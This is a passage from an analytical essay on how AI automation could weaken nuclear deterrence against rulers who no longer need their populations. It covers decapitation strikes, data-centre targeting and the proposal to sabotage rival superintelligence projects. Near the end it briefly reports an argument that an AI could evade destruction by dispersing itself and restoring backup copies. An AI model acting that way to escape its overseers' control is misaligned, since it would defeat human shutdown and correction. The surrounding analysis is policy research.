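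*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It estimates that total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than total human thinking. It predicts that progress will speed up most in mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. It reports that in February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system, which would have to pass a robotics test, in mid-2030.

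Drago and Laine expect a more gradual change. They think AI will improve quickly at tasks that computers can practise and score, but they are unsure how fast it will learn the rest.

The longest forecasts come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead of every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view. Forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier since then.

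A ruler cannot work out from any of these dates when he can do without his people, because a machine that can do a job in a laboratory still has to be built in large numbers and bought. Unions and regulators can delay its adoption further. A ruler deciding on war would also have to rely on the machines he already had.

### Whether people would still matter

Partial automation can make the remaining workers more valuable. If machines take over 95 of a factory's 100 jobs and output triples, far more production depends on the five remaining workers than depended on any five before. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise as AI takes over some tasks and collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. Drago and Laine mention another simulation, in which a few tasks always need people and wages drop sharply but later recover.

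While machines still need people to run them, the population's value as hostages depends on how many workers the ruler needs. A ruler who needs 20 million workers can't move them all out of the cities. If he needs only 20,000 technicians, he can house them and their families in a few remote towns. A strike on the cities would then kill almost nobody he needed. So a ruler's need for the urban population could largely disappear decades before his machines could run without people.

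But the technicians would gain power because they could cut off a ruler's income by striking, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978. They might use that power to oppose a war, especially if their parents lived in the capital.

In democracies, people may keep their power after they stop being useful to their rulers, as retired people seem to have done. Retired people pay less tax than workers, can't go on strike and rarely serve in armies, but they vote, so few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Courts also protect the property of people who pay no tax.

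Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last. If most people lived on government payments, the government would gain leverage over them while they lost leverage over it. Rulers would also risk less by taking away rights, because angry citizens could no longer hurt the economy by refusing to work. On this view, pensioners are weaker evidence than they seem, since they live among working people who expect to grow old themselves. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost no voters work.

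Income from AI may also go to someone other than the ruler. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and Irwin and colleagues warn that multinational companies can move their profits to countries with low taxes. Britain, France and Pakistan might lose taxes on wages and gain little in return. Their leaders would have less money, but unemployed citizens still wouldn't be useful to the treasury, because they would pay no more tax than if a domestic company's AI had displaced them.

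Such a government would, however, have a strong reason to slow automation and keep its people in work. It could also adopt the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a surcharge that a country collects each time someone uses an AI model there, wherever the model's owner is based. Only final consumers would pay it, not businesses, so a government that relied on it would still need its people alive and with money of their own to spend.

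Rulers may also value people for reasons other than their usefulness. Many governments spend heavily on citizens who will never be able to work. But this concern isn't guaranteed. Between January 1940 and August 1941, Hitler's government murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, partly because officials thought them a waste of food and hospital beds. Hitler halted the gassing after relatives protested and Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced it from the pulpit. But the programme had also reached its planned total by then, and doctors went on killing patients by injection and starvation. If the protests helped, it was probably because Hitler was at war and needed the people who were protesting.

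Most rulers are not like Hitler, but this case bears directly on whether a ruler minds less about losing people he doesn't need. Hitler regarded the victims as useless while he still depended on millions of other Germans. Full automation would leave no useful people to protest on behalf of the rest.

### Which rulers would change most

The effect of automation on D depends on what a ruler needs people for now. The table uses the baseline weights for an autocrat who lives on taxes, and the lower revenue loss from the earlier example for an oil-state ruler. The 25 points for an elected leader's political support are an assumption. In the table, full automation means the ruler no longer needs the population for revenue, labour or soldiers, but it doesn't change the ruler's need for supporters or concern for the population.

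| | Revenue and labour | Soldiers | Political support | Concern | D now | D after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 15 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Autocrat who lives on taxes | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Autocrat who lives on oil | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 10 |

The autocrat who lives on taxes loses two-thirds of D and is left with the same D as the oil ruler. If loyal machines also replaced the two autocrats' human supporters, each would keep only the 5 points for concern. The elected leader keeps most of D, but only if elections still decide who governs. If AI let her cancel them safely, she would also keep only those 5 points.

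Halving the tax-dependent autocrat's need for revenue, labour and soldiers would lower D from 30 to 20, below the 25 that the baseline threat requires. This assumes that the need falls in proportion to automation, but the factory example shows that it may not.

China is the clearest case of a nuclear state whose rulers need a large productive population but not its votes, and it has the companies and factories to automate. Russia's rulers need their people in much the same way, but the country is weaker in AI, so they might have to rent the machines from someone else. North Korea would probably change less because the Kim family already spends relatively little on most of its people, though it still makes them farm, mine and serve for years in an army of more than a million.

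## Threatening rulers, their supporters or their machines

In the earlier example, full automation lowers the tax-dependent autocrat's D from 30 to 10, too little to stop him from attacking for a gain of 20. A government trying to deter him could instead threaten his own life, the forces and friends that keep him in power, or the machines that replaced his workers. The threat would work only if he valued the target and believed that the other side could and would still hit it after his first strike. It should also not give him a reason to fire first in a crisis. Cities have an advantage over some of these targets because they cannot move.

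### The ruler's own life

A threat to kill a ruler works regardless of how he earns his money or feels about his people. American planners put enemy leaders on their target lists during the Cold War. Other regime targets include the security forces and the assets of the winning coalition.

The main difficulty is finding the ruler, who can move to a bunker before he attacks. His attack may also have damaged the satellites and radars that the other side would use to look for him. Even a country that has suffered no damage can miss its target. Panda (2022), in *South Korea’s “Decapitation” Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits*, recalls that the United States tried and failed to kill Saddam Hussein at the start of its 2003 invasion of Iraq. American troops then occupied the country and still needed about eight months to find him.

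The threat also has to depend on what the ruler does. Let L be the value he places on staying alive and in power, p₁ his chance of dying if he attacks, and p₀ his chance of dying at the same enemy's hands if he doesn't. Leaving aside his other losses, the threat deters him when

(p₁ − p₀) × L > G

Suppose that L is 60, G is 20 and p₁ is 0.5. If the ruler believes he is safe as long as he does not attack, p₀ is zero and the threat is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is more than G, so he is deterred. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy will kill him anyway, the threat is worth only (0.5 − 0.3) × 60 = 12, which is less than G, so he attacks. A government that wants to deter a ruler by threatening his life therefore has to convince him that it will leave him alone if he keeps the peace.

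### Attacks on leaders in 2025 and 2026

That has become harder for the United States and Israel. During a twelve-day war in June 2025, Israel killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's clerical rulers. Israel's defence minister also said that one aim of the air campaign was to end the existence of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 19, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025). Khamenei survived that war. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government.

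On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within the first hour, a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran killed Khamenei. His daughter, his daughter-in-law and at least one grandchild reportedly died too, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). An attack on the defence council killed the chief of staff, the defence minister and the Guards' new commander. Iran immediately fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, according to Michigan Public's *Iran fires missiles at Israel and Gulf states* (2026).

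A strike also hit a port in Oman. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it was "not our choice", NDTV reported. He said military units had become isolated and were acting on general instructions given in advance.

Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. An Israeli strike had wounded Mojtaba, and by mid-June he still hadn't appeared in public. Iran quickly replaced its dead commanders and fought on until June, when it agreed on a memorandum with the United States to end the war. Its negotiators waited for Mojtaba's public approval before they left for the first talks. According to Axios (2026), he wrote that he opposed the memorandum but authorized it on the advice of the president and the Supreme National Security Council. Araghchi later said, according to Iran International, that he had never met the new leader in person and that only a handful of people had.

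By 9 November the talks had stalled. *Iran live updates* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes and that Washington said it was blockading Iran's ports. *Iran's hardliners see a weakened Trump* (Salem, 2026) reported that some Iranian hardliners believed their country had already won and wanted greater concessions in return for peace.

The Islamic Republic, which had a procedure for choosing a successor and officers ready for promotion, survived Khamenei's death. Iran still had someone who could sign an agreement, although reaching one took more than three months. A nuclear war might allow only hours. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its isolated units could fire only ordinary missiles and drones. If they had held nuclear weapons and similar instructions, they could have destroyed several cities before anyone chose a new leader.

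These attacks provide little evidence about whether threats to leaders deter, because neither was retaliation for a nuclear attack. But they may have made later threats less effective. A ruler on bad terms with Washington now has more reason to think that it might attack him whatever he does, which raises p₀. Korea Daily's *US Maduro Arrest Deepens Kim Jong Un’s Fear of Sudden Nuclear Decapitation* relays an argument from *The Diplomat* that Maduro's capture confirmed Kim's fear of such an attack. The argument is a guess about Kim's private thoughts, but a law his government passed in 2022 seems to reflect the same fear.

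### South Korea's plans and North Korea's law

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it threatens Kim with ordinary missiles and special forces. In September 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test, South Korea disclosed a plan called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation. Military sources told reporters that missiles and shells would destroy every district of Pyongyang where leaders might be hiding, as soon as the North showed any sign of using a nuclear weapon. Such a sign would come before an attack, so Kim could reasonably read this as a threat to strike first. South Korea also has a pre-emptive strike plan called Kill Chain. In March 2024 its defence minister told special forces that if Kim started a war they must "swiftly eliminate the enemy leadership", according to The Washington Times (2024).

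Supporters of plans to kill Kim reason that he, who personally controls the army and its nuclear weapons, might accept losing soldiers and factories but not his own life. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that a credible ability to kill him could end a war and serve as a last-resort deterrent.

Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. South Korea might not know where Kim was. If it bombed one of his many homes while he was elsewhere, he would learn that he was fighting for his life, perhaps in a war he had begun with limited aims. He might also conclude this by mistake, because in any major war South Korea would probably hit underground sites across the North, and one might be close to his hiding place.

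Suppose that missiles are landing near Kim's bunker. He thinks he would have a 50 percent chance of dying if he used nuclear weapons now. The Americans would retaliate, but his strike might destroy some launchers and frighten Seoul into a ceasefire. He will wait if he thinks waiting carries a 20 percent chance of death, but he will fire if he believes the missiles are meant for him and puts that chance at 70 percent. Years of public threats to kill him make him more likely to believe he is the target, so a threat that restrains him in peacetime could push him to use nuclear weapons once a war has started.

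North Korea's law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. If South Korea believes that killing Kim would set off a nuclear attack, it has less reason to try, and Kim has less reason to take its threat seriously.

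APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu, compares the automatic strike to Perimeter, a Russian system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership. It launches a missile that transmits firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles on land and at sea. Lee thinks North Korea will probably try to build a similar system in the long term. He doubts that the law gives field commanders authority to launch.

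Panda takes that possibility more seriously. In the 1950s the United States authorized some field units to use nuclear weapons, so that the president's death would not prevent retaliation. Kim might do the same in a crisis, but a general who can launch without him also gains leverage over him. An automatic system would avoid that problem, because it can't plot against him while he is alive. But it could make a disastrous mistake, because North Korea's early-warning system is weak, according to Lee, and a machine might have to infer an attack on Kim from nearby explosions and a dead telephone line.

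In 2026 North Korea wrote procedures for nuclear command into its constitution, as Han (2026) explains in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*. The text it published online in November expanded Kim's authority over the weapons, according to Cole (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*. Han estimates that the country has about 60 to 100 weapons and can produce material for another 7 to 18 a year. A larger arsenal makes it more likely that some weapons would survive an attack on Kim and that somebody would fire them.

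South Korea's threat to kill Kim is most believable as an answer to an all-out nuclear attack, when South Korea would have little left to lose. It is less believable if he uses one small nuclear weapon against a port, because an attempt on his life might make him use the rest. Against such limited attacks, Panda prefers denial, which means using South Korea's missiles against the North's launchers and protecting bases and civilians so that a small nuclear strike would gain Kim little. The Quincy Institute, a Washington research group, similarly advises keeping punishment as a last resort and scaling back the plans for pre-emption.

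### Security forces and supporters' wealth

Rulers value their security forces most when they fear their own people. On 19 June 2025, during the war with Israel, Ali Khamenei gave command of the Guards' ground forces to a general who had helped to suppress dissent. The Institute for the Study of War thought the appointment might reflect fear of unrest. Gulf News' *From Khamenei to commanders* records that the strikes of 2026 killed commanders of the Guards and of the Basij, a militia that puts down protests. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran*, Mojtaba Khamenei put a former intelligence chief, Hossein Taeb, back in charge of the Basij, and Iranian state media understood that he wanted it to watch the population more closely.

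These appointments suggest that a ruler would hate to lose such forces, but he can replace their commanders quickly. Destroying the forces would mean hitting barracks and police stations in most towns. Doing so with nuclear weapons would also kill many of the people who might overthrow him once his police were gone. If robots guarded him instead, he could keep some in tunnels.

A ruler's supporters are easier to find than he is, and their foreign property is easier still. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, as well as villas, yachts and bank accounts belonging to men close to Vladimir Putin, but he continued the war. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said nobody could have predicted the freeze on the reserves. If so, fear of it did not help deter the invasion. Western governments can still threaten to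 confiscate these assets, but they can no longer use the threat of freezing them.

A threat to supporters' wealth is fairly believable because governments can carry it out without killing anyone. It also gives a ruler no reason to launch his missiles early. But he can often compensate them from other income, as Slobodan Milosevic did, and the threat is probably too weak to stop a ruler who badly wants a war. In an automated economy, his richest supporters might own the companies that run the machines. An attack on the data centres and factories would then hurt both them and the ruler.

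### Machines as hostages

Suppose the tax-dependent autocrat values his machines at 20, the weight he once gave to his people's revenue, labour and military service. He still gives political support and concern a weight of 10, so retaliation against both the cities and the machines would restore D to 30 and deter him again. But D must stay above 25 to deter him, so retaliation must destroy more than three-quarters of the machines' value to him.

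Large data centres are good targets for retaliation in some respects. They use as much electricity as a city and give off heat, and satellites can photograph them during construction. A submarine crew could carry their coordinates for years. A president might also find it easier to order an attack on a remote building full of computers than on several million people, so the threat could be more believable than a threat to cities.

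An attacker could instead hit the power supply. Substations stand in the open, and large transformers can take years to replace. But a data centre with its own power plant would keep running if the public grid failed, while hospitals and water pumps might not. Russia has bombed Ukraine's grid repeatedly since October 2022 without making the Ukrainian government surrender.

A factory that makes advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so losing one would be a serious loss. But a ruler would feel the effects slowly, because the chips he already had would keep working. Many countries also buy their best chips from Taiwan, and destroying a Taiwanese factory to punish a ruler in Moscow would mainly punish the Taiwanese.

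Automated factories would be closer to what the ruler needs in a war. If they made his drones and robots, losing them would weaken his army within weeks or months. He could store weapons before attacking, but he would still need the factories to recover afterwards.

Threatening machines could also make a crisis more dangerous. If the same computers ran the economy and directed the army, an enemy would have a strong reason to destroy them at the start of a war. The ruler would know this and might want to use his weapons while the computers still worked. Threatening data centres that ran only the civilian economy would be safer, but an enemy could not easily tell what was running inside them.

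### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A prominent proposal for threatening AI infrastructure aims to stop one country from dominating the others, rather than to punish an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals will sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would fear that the project's owner could use the AI to dominate them or could lose control of it. The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which both sides could retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

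Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. Spies first read developers' messages and watch their sites. Saboteurs then secretly interfere with a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the model turns out badly. If that fails, hackers can openly attack the data centre's cooling or electricity, and missiles can destroy the building or its power plant. In the most severe attacks, states strike many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

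A ruler threatened with nuclear retaliation keeps his cities as long as he doesn't attack, but under MAIM he can lose a data centre because of what he is building in it, even if he has attacked nobody. The sabotage itself stops the project, so MAIM relies more on denial than on punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM adds to mutual assured destruction rather than replacing it.

They also advise governments to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on the computers would spare the people. This would probably save lives in a campaign of sabotage, but it would weaken threats against cities. If a ruler's data centres are in the suburbs of his capital, a warhead aimed at the capital destroys them too. Strategists use the term co-location for different kinds of target that are close enough to be destroyed together. If the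 computers are in a desert, he can lose every city and still have his computers, unless the enemy has reserved weapons for them as well.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims about a race between the United States and China. Each of his estimates assumes that the claims above it in the table are true.

| Claim | Estimate | A reason for doubt |
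|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | Even superintelligence might not overcome China's nuclear weapons |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% | China may fear escalation, and no clear line marks when to act |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | It might carry on underground or across many sites |

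Multiplying the three estimates gives a chance of about 25 percent that sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow AI development as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and modest changes to them could roughly double the result. If each were 80 percent, the chance would be about 51 percent.

The lack of a clear red line is a serious problem because the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably take more risks if they knew that no NATO country would do so.

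MAIM also partly depends on threats against cities. In Delaney's third claim, the United States gives up its project mainly because it fears a world war, not the loss of some computers. An American president today has plenty of reasons to fear such a war. A ruler who no longer minded losing his cities would have fewer reasons to back down at the highest levels of escalation, and might simply rebuild the computers.

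### Dispersal, hardening and copies

Attackers have already hit data centres in wartime. Microsoft reported that a Russian cruise missile struck a Ukrainian government data centre early in the 2022 invasion. A week before the war, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let the state keep its data in commercial data centres. Officials moved much of it to servers elsewhere in Europe, and the government kept working. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a near miss had damaged a third in Bahrain. Online services in the region failed, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

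Those customers could move because there were spare computers elsewhere. A trained AI model is a set of files, and a ruler could keep copies in a dozen bunkers, so no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. The copies would save him the cost of training the model again, but to run an economy with it, he would still need enormous numbers of working chips and the electricity to power them.

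The ruler could spread the chips over more sites. Suppose his enemy has enough surviving weapons to destroy the cities, plus ten for data centres, and each weapon destroys one site. The ruler's 20 points for machines are spread evenly across the sites, and the chance of retaliation is 80 percent, as in the baseline example.

| Data centre sites | Share of computing destroyed | D | Expected loss |
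|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 30 | 24 |
| 20 | 50% | 20 | 16 |
| 100 | 10% | 12 | 9.6 |

The ruler holds back from attacking for a gain of 20 if he has ten sites, but attacks if he has twenty. His enemy could restore the threat by aiming more weapons at the new sites, but the ruler could then build even more sites. Threats against cities were supposed to avoid this kind of race, which is the same as that between warheads and missile silos.

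A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could partly defeat dispersal, because its electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set American AI back by years. They would also cut off electricity to millions of people, so the threat would lose much of the advantage of sparing civilians.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that protecting a project to build superintelligence this way could push its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding more chips later might be impossible, and enemies could sabotage the site during construction.

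These obstacles support MAIM more than they would support a threat to punish a ruler whose army and ministries are automated. MAIM targets the training of the most advanced models, which currently needs very large numbers of chips working closely together. But a finished model can run as separate copies in many smaller data centres. A ruler who only wanted to keep his army and ministries running after a war might therefore need to bury just a fraction of his computers. He would lose much of his economy but perhaps not his power.

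### When machines replace soldiers

Some strategists expect automation to make civilians more attractive targets. Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that replacing soldiers with machines will weaken restraint against attacking civilians. In his account, war settles disputes partly because it hurts both sides and shows each how much the other will endure. If only robots fight, the loser of a battle loses money but few lives, and can build more robots instead of giving in. An enemy who wants to force a concession then has to hurt civilians, because there are no soldiers on the battlefield to hurt.

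Gartzke expects robot warfare to lead to attacks on people first in conflicts where only one side has robots. Fighters who cannot reach the people controlling a drone will look for other citizens of the country that sent it to attack. He points to Somalia, where a warlord's forces killed 18 Americans in 1993 and President Clinton then withdrew US troops. If both sides have robots, the winner can destroy the loser's factories, which would matter more as military power came to depend less on people. If robots also staffed the factories, such an attack might kill nobody. But a determined government could still refuse to concede, and Gartzke thinks the winner would then target the loser's people.

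Gartzke finds a precedent in the Second World War. Britain and the United States had invested in bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, but their crews could rarely hit military targets and ended up bombing whole cities. This is good evidence that a technology meant to save lives can lead to attacks on civilians, but weaker evidence that such attacks work. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with changing Japan's plans in 1945, but the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria in the same week. Robert Pape found that conventional bombing of civilians rarely made governments give in.

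Gartzke also allows that robot forces might become so important to a state's survival that rulers would be reluctant to risk them, and would either send people to fight instead or avoid war altogether. In the First World War, Britain and Germany mostly kept their battle fleets in port because they were too valuable to lose. If rulers came to value robot forces as highly, the machines themselves would be worth threatening.

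His main prediction assumes that governments mind losing their people. He argues that human lives have special value in rich societies, where labour is scarce. He concedes that sparing civilians makes military sense "when an opponent does not much value the lives of its citizens". In his conclusion he suggests that military machines will make it cheaper for elites to repress ordinary people and less useful to win their loyalty. But if elites came to need people less, killing those people would put less pressure on the elites, so an enemy would gain less from it.

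Gartzke's prediction and the argument that automation weakens threats against cities could both be right, at different times. Armies may automate before economies do. If machines replaced only the tax-dependent autocrat's soldiers, D would fall from 30 to 25, so he would still value his people five-sixths as much as before. Gartzke's temptation would be strongest then, because his enemies would have few soldiers to kill but he would still need his population. It would weaken later if machines also replaced his workers and the taxes they pay.

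They could also both be right, in different countries. An elected leader may send robots to war because voters hate casualties, but those voters are still valuable hostages. An autocrat may buy the same robots so that he no longer depends on his subjects. In a war between the two, the autocrat's threats against cities would be more effective than the elected leader's.

A third possibility is worse for civilians. Whether an attacker spares them depends on what he thinks he would gain by killing them, and he may misjudge how much their ruler cares. A commander who has no soldiers to shoot at and can't find the ruler's computers may bomb the cities simply because he can reach them. More civilians could then die, even though threatening them had done little to prevent the war.

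## Whether deterrence would hold

A threat to destroy a city also threatens the life and power of a ruler who stays there, so it may still deter him after automation ends his need for the population. This is an objection to the argument that threats against cities will then deter less, and that deterrence will fail unless states threaten other targets.

### The baseline example after automation

Suppose that machines take over four-fifths of the work for which the tax-dependent autocrat used to need people. He still wants some engineers and officers, so the population is not quite as useless to him as under full automation. The weight he gives to lost revenue and labour falls from 15 to 3, and the weight he gives to lost soldiers falls from 5 to 1. Political support and concern stay at 5 each. Then

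D = 3 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 14

p × D = 0.8 × 14 = 11.2

The gain from attacking is still 20, so he attacks. Safer submarines or a larger arsenal aimed at the same cities would not stop him, because he would lose only 14 even if retaliation were certain.

Now suppose that he lives in the capital, expects to lose both his life and his rule if a warhead hits it, and gives the two together a weight of 20. Then

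D = 14 + 20 = 34

p × D = 0.8 × 34 = 27.2

The ruler holds back, although his enemy hasn't changed any targets. Automation has still weakened the threat. If the baseline had included his life and rule, D would have been 50 and the expected loss 40. A prize worth 30 would tempt him now, but it would not have tempted him before automation.

The total of 34 also includes losses he would never feel. A dead ruler has no use for taxes, soldiers or supporters, just as Acton's adversary has little use for missiles once he has lost his army and economy. If the ruler expects to die, only his life and rule (20) and his concern for the people he leaves behind (5) should count. D is then 25 and the expected loss is exactly 20, so he has no reason to prefer peace.

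Even with the full total, the threat depends on his chance of escape. Let R be the weight he gives to his life and rule, and q the chance that retaliation would take them from him. The threat deters him when

p × (14 + q × R) > G

If R is 20, q must be above 55 percent. A ruler who thinks his bunker gives him an even chance of surviving in power therefore attacks. The table shows how high q must be for other values of R and p, with G still at 20.

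| Weight of life and rule (R) | Retaliation 50% likely | Retaliation 80% likely | Retaliation certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never enough | Never enough | 60% |
| 20 | Never enough | 55% | 30% |
| 40 | 65% | 28% | 15% |
| 60 | 43% | 18% | 10% |

A ruler who values his life and power at 60 would risk a nuclear war only if he had a very good bunker, while one who values them at 10 would hardly need a bunker. The decision also depends on the prize. If it is worth 10, the threat of losing his cities would deter a ruler even if he were perfectly safe himself. If it is worth 30, a ruler who values his life and power at 20 would attack at the usual 80 percent chance of retaliation, even if he were sure that retaliation would kill him.

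Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, mentioned them in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast. A ruler planning a surprise attack could enter one beforehand, but he might not reach it in time if a border clash grew into a nuclear war over a few days. Surviving underground would not guarantee that he kept power, because he would still have to communicate his orders to people outside and then get out of the bunker.

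A ruler could also move his government. In 2005 Myanmar's generals moved their capital from Yangon, the country's largest city, to Naypyidaw, a new town about 320 kilometres to the north. Automation would make such a move easier because there would be fewer officials to house. But an enemy could target the new capital with one or two more warheads, and might find the threat easier to make because fewer civilians live there. Moving to a known location therefore protects a ruler much less than hiding, or digging deeper than the enemy's weapons can reach.

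### Fallout, famine and nuclear winter

A ruler who survives in a bunker still has to live in whatever is left outside. Fallout is the easiest of the lasting dangers to wait out. Its radiation falls roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. Caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, could spoil farmland for decades, but a ruler with a few months' supplies could avoid the worst of the radiation.

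Smoke from burning cities might rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cool the planet (nuclear winter), causing famine that could last for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would rise that high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found much less cooling.

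Even the worst of these estimates might not frighten a sheltered ruler, because the famine would mostly kill people whose labour he no longer needs. He and a thousand technicians and relatives could live for ten years on about 2,000 tonnes of grain, which would fit in one large silo. The famine would matter more to him if he cared about the nation's survival, but even if the prospect of it doubled his concern from 5 to 10, the expected loss from the cities would rise only to 15.2.

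A nuclear winter might disrupt a ruler's machines more than it harmed the ruler himself. Darker skies would reduce the output of solar panels, and the foreign factories that made his spare parts might close because their workers were starving. A country that produced its own chips, transformers and fuel could cope better, but few countries produce all three.

Unlike the other losses in D, nuclear winter could harm a ruler even if the enemy never fired back, because his own attack could set enough cities on fire to cause it. If he gives this harm a weight of 10 and considers it certain, his expected loss rises from the 11.2 due to retaliation to 21.2, slightly more than the prize. But missile silos are mostly in open country, so an attack confined to them would burn much less, and he might not expect a nuclear winter.

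### Contests of nerve

Most crises between nuclear powers are about who backs down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Rodriguez that, according to Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, nuclear weapons make these contests depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves". In their view, the winner is the side that cares more about the issue or will accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

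Suppose two rulers quarrel over something worth 5 to each of them, and every step either takes to frighten the other raises the chance of an accidental nuclear war. A ruler continues as long as that chance multiplied by D, his loss from such a war, is less than 5, so the highest risk he accepts is 5 ÷ D. The table leaves out the rulers' own lives and power.

| Rulers | D for each | Highest risk each accepts | Who gains |
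|---|---|---|---|
| Both need their people | 30 and 30 | 17% and 17% | Neither |
| Only one needs his people | 30 and 14 | 17% and 36% | The one who doesn't |
| Neither needs his people | 14 and 14 | 36% and 36% | Neither |

When both rulers need their people, each can threaten the other's cities, and the one who cares more about the dispute usually wins. If the dispute is worth 8 to one of them, he will accept a 27 percent risk. Wealth matters much less. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet Washington cannot force Moscow to give way on matters it considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, but they have little more success in forcing Kim Jong Un to give way.

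When only one ruler needs his people, threats against cities mainly deter that ruler. He expects to lose 24 if he attacks for a prize worth 20, so the automated ruler's threat deters him. The automated ruler expects to lose only 11.2 if he attacks for the same prize, so he is not deterred. He can also push harder in a crisis.

But the automated ruler would lose this advantage if he demanded his rival's independence. That might be worth 15 to the rival, who would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent and outlast him. The automated ruler would do better to make a series of small demands, such as a border post this year and a fishing ground the next, none of which his rival would run a 36 percent risk to keep. His main danger would be misjudging which demand his rival considered vital.

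If two rulers don't need their people, each would lose little that he values if the other destroyed his cities. Neither gains an advantage, but a crisis between them could reach a 36 percent chance of nuclear war before either backed down, compared with 17 percent for rulers who need their people. If both rulers live in their capitals and give their own lives and rule a weight of 20, these maximum risks fall to about 15 percent for rulers who don't need their people and 10 percent for those who do. The difference narrows because automation doesn't affect how much a ruler wants to live.

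Real leaders do not follow this arithmetic closely. Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's adviser, wrote that the president had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Kennedy needed the American people and by all accounts cared about them, yet he seems to have run a risk as high as the table gives for a ruler with machines. He may have valued the outcome very highly, or events may have led him to take more risk than he would have chosen.

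### Whether automation rewards indifference

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* asks whether a country far ahead in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It argues that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's, because China has advanced AI of its own, but that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would be more vulnerable. They could face a disarming attack, or a slow economic decline that would leave them with little influence beyond their missiles.

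A reader objected that the threat of retaliation might not deter an AI much. The AI could disperse its computers, restore destroyed copies from backups, and accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The essay's author replied with three claims that apply to states as well as to AI systems.

One claim is that a government which places little value on what it already has needs a smaller military lead before it will strike. A government that values its civilians has to be almost sure of winning without a catastrophic response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for a nuclear first strike that supports this:

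V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

V* is the smallest prize that makes a first strike worthwhile, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, and I is the cost of the attempt. In this model, the attacker wins the prize only if the strike succeeds and suffers a loss of D if it fails. If we leave out I, a ruler attacks for a prize of 20 when π is at least D ÷ (D + 20). He needs a 60 percent chance of success when D is 30, but only 41 percent when D is 14.

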